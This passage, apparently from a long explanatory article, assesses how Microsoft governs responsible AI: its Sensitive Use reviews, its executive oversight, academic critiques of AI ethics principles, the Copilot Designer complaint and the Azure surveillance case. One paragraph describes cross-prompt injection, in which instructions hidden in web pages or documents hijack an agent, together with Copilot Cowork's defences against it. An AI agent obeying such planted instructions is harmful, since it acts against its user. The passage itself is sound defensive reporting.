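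The reviewers allowed a trial of both prison uses. The agency had to keep people in control of the system, train the staff who used it, exchange feedback with Microsoft, and consult Microsoft again before using the system for anything else. The distinction makes technical sense, since a prison can control lighting and camera angles and has a limited set of faces to match. But prisoners have little freedom to refuse a scan, and the published account does not mention whether the reviewers considered this.

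Reviewers can also restrict a product for all its customers. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. The insurer Progressive used it to give its online customer service the voice of Flo, a character from its advertisements, but a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone. After a Sensitive Use review, Microsoft limited access to the service, defined acceptable uses, and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes part in creating the voice. In 2022 it announced similar limits for facial recognition, which would be available only to customers and partners that Microsoft manages directly, and only for approved purposes.

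The reviews of Microsoft's own recent products mostly concern safeguards. One of these products is Copilot Cowork, an agent released in 2026 that can send emails and manage calendars in a company's Microsoft 365 software. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team, a group of employees who attack systems to find weaknesses, identified its main risks. These included cross-prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent that reads it.

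Cowork must now get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It can access only data the user can access, and it flags suspected injection attacks. It also refuses requests to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. Microsoft released it through an early-access program in late March and made it generally available in June.

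These are meaningful limits, especially the refusal to rate employees, since some employers might have paid for ratings. However, in its account, Microsoft credits most of the safeguards to the product team and doesn't identify which ones the reviewers required, so some might have existed without a review.

The account of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices, has the same problem. Reviewers and the product team worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The team designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, and Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026. Both recent cases ended in a release, and the clearest public example of a refusal is the police request from 2018.

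### Who has the final say

Responsible AI Champions are at the bottom of the chain of authority. Their managers nominate them, and they do the work on top of their full-time jobs. Microsoft deliberately had them advise teams rather than enforce the rules. In each division, lead champions help spread the rules, a division leader organizes the work, and a corporate vice president is accountable for whether the division follows the rules.

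Those vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which oversees the whole program and meets every quarter under Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. Above it, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board receives regular reports and gives guidance. Microsoft does not mention the committee deciding individual cases in its public descriptions.

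This arrangement puts powerful people in charge of responsible AI, but some of them also have strong reasons to release products. In late 2022, another Microsoft executive told staff that pressure from Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get the latest models to customers quickly was "very, very high." Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) reported the remark, from audio obtained by the newsletter Platformer, after Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team. A reviewer who wants to delay a major launch may have to persuade an executive who wants it out soon, though Scott's two roles don't prove that he would overrule the reviewer.

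Internal reviewers can examine confidential products long before launch, as Aether did with GPT-4, and they know whom to call when a team needs to change something. An outside board is not necessarily better. Axios reported that Google appointed one in 2019 and disbanded it a week later after protests over its membership.

Outsiders test some of Microsoft's work. In the year covered by the 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones, such as biological and cyber weapons. In early 2025, an independent auditor certified the management system behind Microsoft 365 Copilot against an international standard. These outsiders can find faults and recommend changes, but Microsoft's executives decide whether to release a product.

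## Do the principles restrain the company?

The six principles restrain Microsoft in places, mostly where the Responsible AI Standard turns them into a step that a reviewer checks. Critics of corporate AI ethics think this falls well short. They argue that such principles are too vague to guide anyone, that commercial pressure overrides them, that companies judge their own conduct, and that the rules cover products better than they cover customers. The charge of vagueness is the weakest against Microsoft, because the Standard is fairly specific. Microsoft has more trouble answering the complaint that nobody outside the company enforces the rules.

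### Are the principles too vague to follow?

The philosopher Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, where a short list of principles has had real influence. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a formal duty to serve the patient's interests, while a company's staff owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, and it has ethics committees, precedents and other tested ways of applying a principle to a case. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, who may also lose the license to practice. AI developers have little of this, so Mittelstadt expected agreement on words like "fairness" to hide disagreements that appear only when developers have to build a system.

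Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, called the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. In Munn's view, they are meaningless because a company can define "fairness" to suit a product it has already planned. They are isolated because engineers come from degree courses that largely ignore ethics, as does the industry they join, and toothless because there is no penalty for breaking them. Munn also considered the principles a costly distraction from more useful work, such as auditing systems for accuracy.

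Defenders of ethical guidelines reply that a broad principle can be useful because no single definition of fairness suits every case. Suppose a lender's model labels applicants as high or low risk. In both of two groups, 60 percent of the people labeled high risk would default, as would 10 percent of those labeled low risk. The labels therefore mean the same for everyone, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But defaults are more common in group A. With invented figures for 100 applicants from each group, the results would be:

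| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| High risk, would default | 36 | 12 |
| High risk, would repay | 24 | 8 |
| Labeled low risk | 40 | 80 |
| Low risk, would default | 4 | 8 |
| Low risk, would repay | 36 | 72 |
| Share of reliable borrowers labeled high risk | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

If the lender refuses everyone labeled high risk, it turns away 40 percent of the reliable borrowers in group A but only 10 percent of those in group B, which is unfair by another reasonable definition. With an imperfect model, the lender can close this gap only by letting at least one label mean something different in each group.

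No principle can settle that choice in advance for every product, but a good guideline can make developers choose a measure, record the choice and tell people about it. On this view, a requirement is clear enough if a person can tell whether a team has met it, even if the requirement does not explain how to do so. Much of v2 passes that test. For example, a reviewer can see whether a team set a limit on the gap between groups and told customers about any gap that remained. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) makes a related argument that companies should use their own principles as the criteria for internal audits before release.

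Microsoft at least has a method for applying its principles, one of the things Mittelstadt found missing, although nobody has shown that it works as well as medicine's. The Standard doesn't give people affected by a system anything like a patient's claim on a doctor, and teams still set most of their own targets. Defenders of guidelines also concede that enforcement has to come from elsewhere, such as law or certified standards, which is much of what Munn meant by "toothless".

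Munn also cites an experiment that McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill reported in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read a short version of the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and had a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each of 11 dilemmas.

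The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during emissions tests. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 of 49 were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of 56 who had not seen it. None of the 19 students who recognized the Volkswagen story would write the software, which hints that people may learn more from a well-known scandal than from a list of values.

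The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, and participants reported what they intended to do rather than making real decisions. The comparison group had also read an appeal to ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general one. More importantly for Microsoft, it did not test enforced rules, since nobody had to fill in an Impact Assessment, convince a reviewer or risk a delayed launch. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior, but that codes did have an effect when organizations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

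### When a launch is waiting

The best-documented case of commercial pressure at Microsoft is the end of its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the principles. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the vice president who described the pressure to ship OpenAI's models quickly, told staff that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

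The team had recently written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts. Its testers found that a prompt with little more than an artist's name could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking those names. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

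Microsoft also said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Its later figures support this. In May 2023 it counted nearly 350 people, just over a third of them full-time, and a year later it reported more than 400, more than half of them full-time. Moving specialists into product teams can make sense because they can influence a design earlier, but they report to managers with launch dates to meet. Former members also said their team had filled a gap by showing designers how the official principles applied to their work. The headcount is good evidence against the claim that Microsoft abandoned responsible AI, but it doesn't show whether the remaining staff could delay a product that executives wanted quickly.

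Interviews suggest that this pressure is common in the industry. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at unnamed technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff often arrived shortly before a launch, when changes were most expensive. Companies rewarded growth and revenue, which are easy to count. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

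Some interviewees had influence, but it depended on tact and friendly managers. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make "a better product". Another left a company because he expected to have to become a whistleblower one day, with no protection. Ali and colleagues therefore thought "ethics washing", the charge that companies use ethical language for show, was too simple an explanation. Many of the staff were sincere and changed some products, but they lacked authority. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the sample may not be typical.

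The interviewees wanted companies to require ethics reviews early in development and to give ethics staff the power to order changes. Microsoft's Standard does require early review. It also partly addresses a complaint from engineers in the study, who wanted to know whether the passing score on a fairness test was 80 or 85 percent. Version 2 of the Standard requires teams to choose a passing score, although they may choose one that is easy to meet.

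*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Before 2023, fairness testing usually depended on a few enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. Since then, more companies have set up regular procedures and specialist jobs, and some consider good documentation when they judge employees' performance. Yet more than 120 of the studies, from across the whole period, reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

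Lack of knowledge is a problem too. Some practitioners in the reviewed studies ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. The same can happen under a rulebook that lets teams choose their own measures. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which if anything makes its unflattering findings more persuasive. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two were controlled experiments, so Deng and colleagues had much more evidence about how practitioners see their work than about whether products became safer.

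In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that oversight can lose its influence under competition even while the committees and policies stay in place. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, and finds conflict "less visible" at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. The study is weak evidence against Microsoft because Frimpong chose companies that already had documented controversies, coded the documents alone, and identifies no Microsoft product on which executives overruled reviewers. Less visible conflict could mean Microsoft's system works better, or that its staff keep disputes private.

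### Microsoft as its own judge

In his 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, warned that ethics was becoming an easy substitute for law. He proposed minimum conditions for taking ethical commitments seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight and published reasons for decisions. Microsoft only partly meets these conditions because its own executives have the final say.

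In a harsher accusation from 2019, which Munn quotes, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, described "ethical AI" as part of a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions on controversial technologies. Microsoft has repeatedly asked for laws, so the simplest version of this charge doesn't fit it. The narrower charge that companies favor laws they find acceptable fits better. In 2020, Microsoft's home state of Washington passed a law, which the company supported, that regulated government use of facial recognition without banning it. The law's sponsor in the state senate also worked for Microsoft. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, so ethical pledges did not prevent regulation there, though it is hard to know whether they delayed or softened it.

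In 2024, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, filed a complaint because he disagreed with the company's judgement about its image generator, Copilot Designer. He had tested the tool in his own time. According to CNBC, it produced images of sexualized women in violent scenes, teenagers with assault rifles, and underage drinking. CNBC also recreated such images itself.

Jones began reporting problems in December 2023. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powered the tool. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft's legal department told him to delete. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. He said he had repeatedly urged the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that Microsoft had refused. He also wanted the Android app's rating changed from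 suitable for everyone to mature. He asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports of AI incidents.

Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for raising them. Within days of CNBC's report, it blocked some of the prompts that Jones had flagged. The company may already have been working on those fixes, and an employee who demands a product's withdrawal is not always right. Still, Jones had spent three months using internal channels, and the visible change followed the publicity. His request for an independent review was reasonable, because the people who had handled his reports would otherwise be judging their own work.

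Microsoft has published a Responsible AI Transparency Report every year since 2024. These reports contain useful detail on particular products, but Microsoft chooses what goes into them.

The other reassurance is certification by an outside auditor against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Microsoft names Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and its development platform Foundry among the certified products. The standard covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to run its AI work. The organization must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, carry out internal audits and correct the failures it finds. The auditor examines documents and interviews staff to check that these procedures exist and that people follow them.

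The certificate does not mean that a product is safe. Suppose a team finds that its speech service works worse for Black speakers, records the gap and has a manager approve a plan to deal with it. An auditor could find that the team followed the procedure even if the service still worked badly for those speakers. ISO/IEC 42001 also includes a process for reporting concerns about AI. An auditor can confirm that Microsoft has such a process without deciding whether the company should have withdrawn Copilot Designer when Jones asked. The certificate is useful evidence of orderly management, and it makes it harder for Microsoft to claim procedures it does not follow.

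### What customers do with the technology

Much of the Standard applies to systems that Microsoft designs or deploys, but a customer can do serious harm with ordinary cloud services that no Responsible AI reviewer has examined. This became a public controversy in 2025 because of the Israeli military's use of Azure.

In January 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's military had relied more heavily on Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Microsoft said in May that internal and external reviews had found no evidence to date that the military had used its technology to target or harm people there. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August the same outlets reported that Unit 8200, the military's surveillance agency, had used Azure to store recordings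 of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September 2025 Brad Smith announced that the company had disabled some services, including certain cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. His main reason was that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which its standard terms of service prohibit. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

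The Responsible AI Standard probably had little to do with this decision. Storing recordings does not in itself involve AI, so a customer could do it without triggering a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft acted under its terms of service, which had been in force throughout but had not prevented the storage. Outside reporting prompted the investigation, and Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which he said drew on information Microsoft could not access. *Because of the IDF surveillance storm* (2026), a Hebrew article by the Israeli journalist Gali Fialkov, also traces the inquiry to the three outlets. Employees had also protested for months, and Microsoft had fired several of them, but it is unclear how much their campaign influenced the decision.

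Microsoft has a fair reason for not finding the recordings itself. It promises not to read customers' files, and a hospital or a newspaper would not want a cloud company searching its data for misconduct. It therefore investigated using its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, but it presumably held many of these before the Guardian published its August report. A company can look into a military intelligence agency's unusually large use of storage without opening any of the files.

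Microsoft seemed to acknowledge the gap in June 2026, when it announced changes. It will tighten its human rights controls, check contracts with security agencies worldwide more strictly, and open new channels for employees to report concerns, according to another Hebrew report, *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* (Edelson, 2026). These measures address customers more directly than v2 does, and the new channels might help the next employee in Jones's position.

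ynet's *Join the workers' intifada* (2026) reported in Hebrew that a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over what he described as the company's support for Unit 8200. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) reported that on 7 December 2026 a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent Microsoft a second warning that its remaining contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law.

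The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that the restrictions were also complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. The case suggests that the cut-off had practical effects, but it does not show how much surveillance the cut-off prevented, since a customer can move its data to another provider. It is also unclear how Microsoft will check that security agencies obey the stricter rules if it still cannot see what they store.
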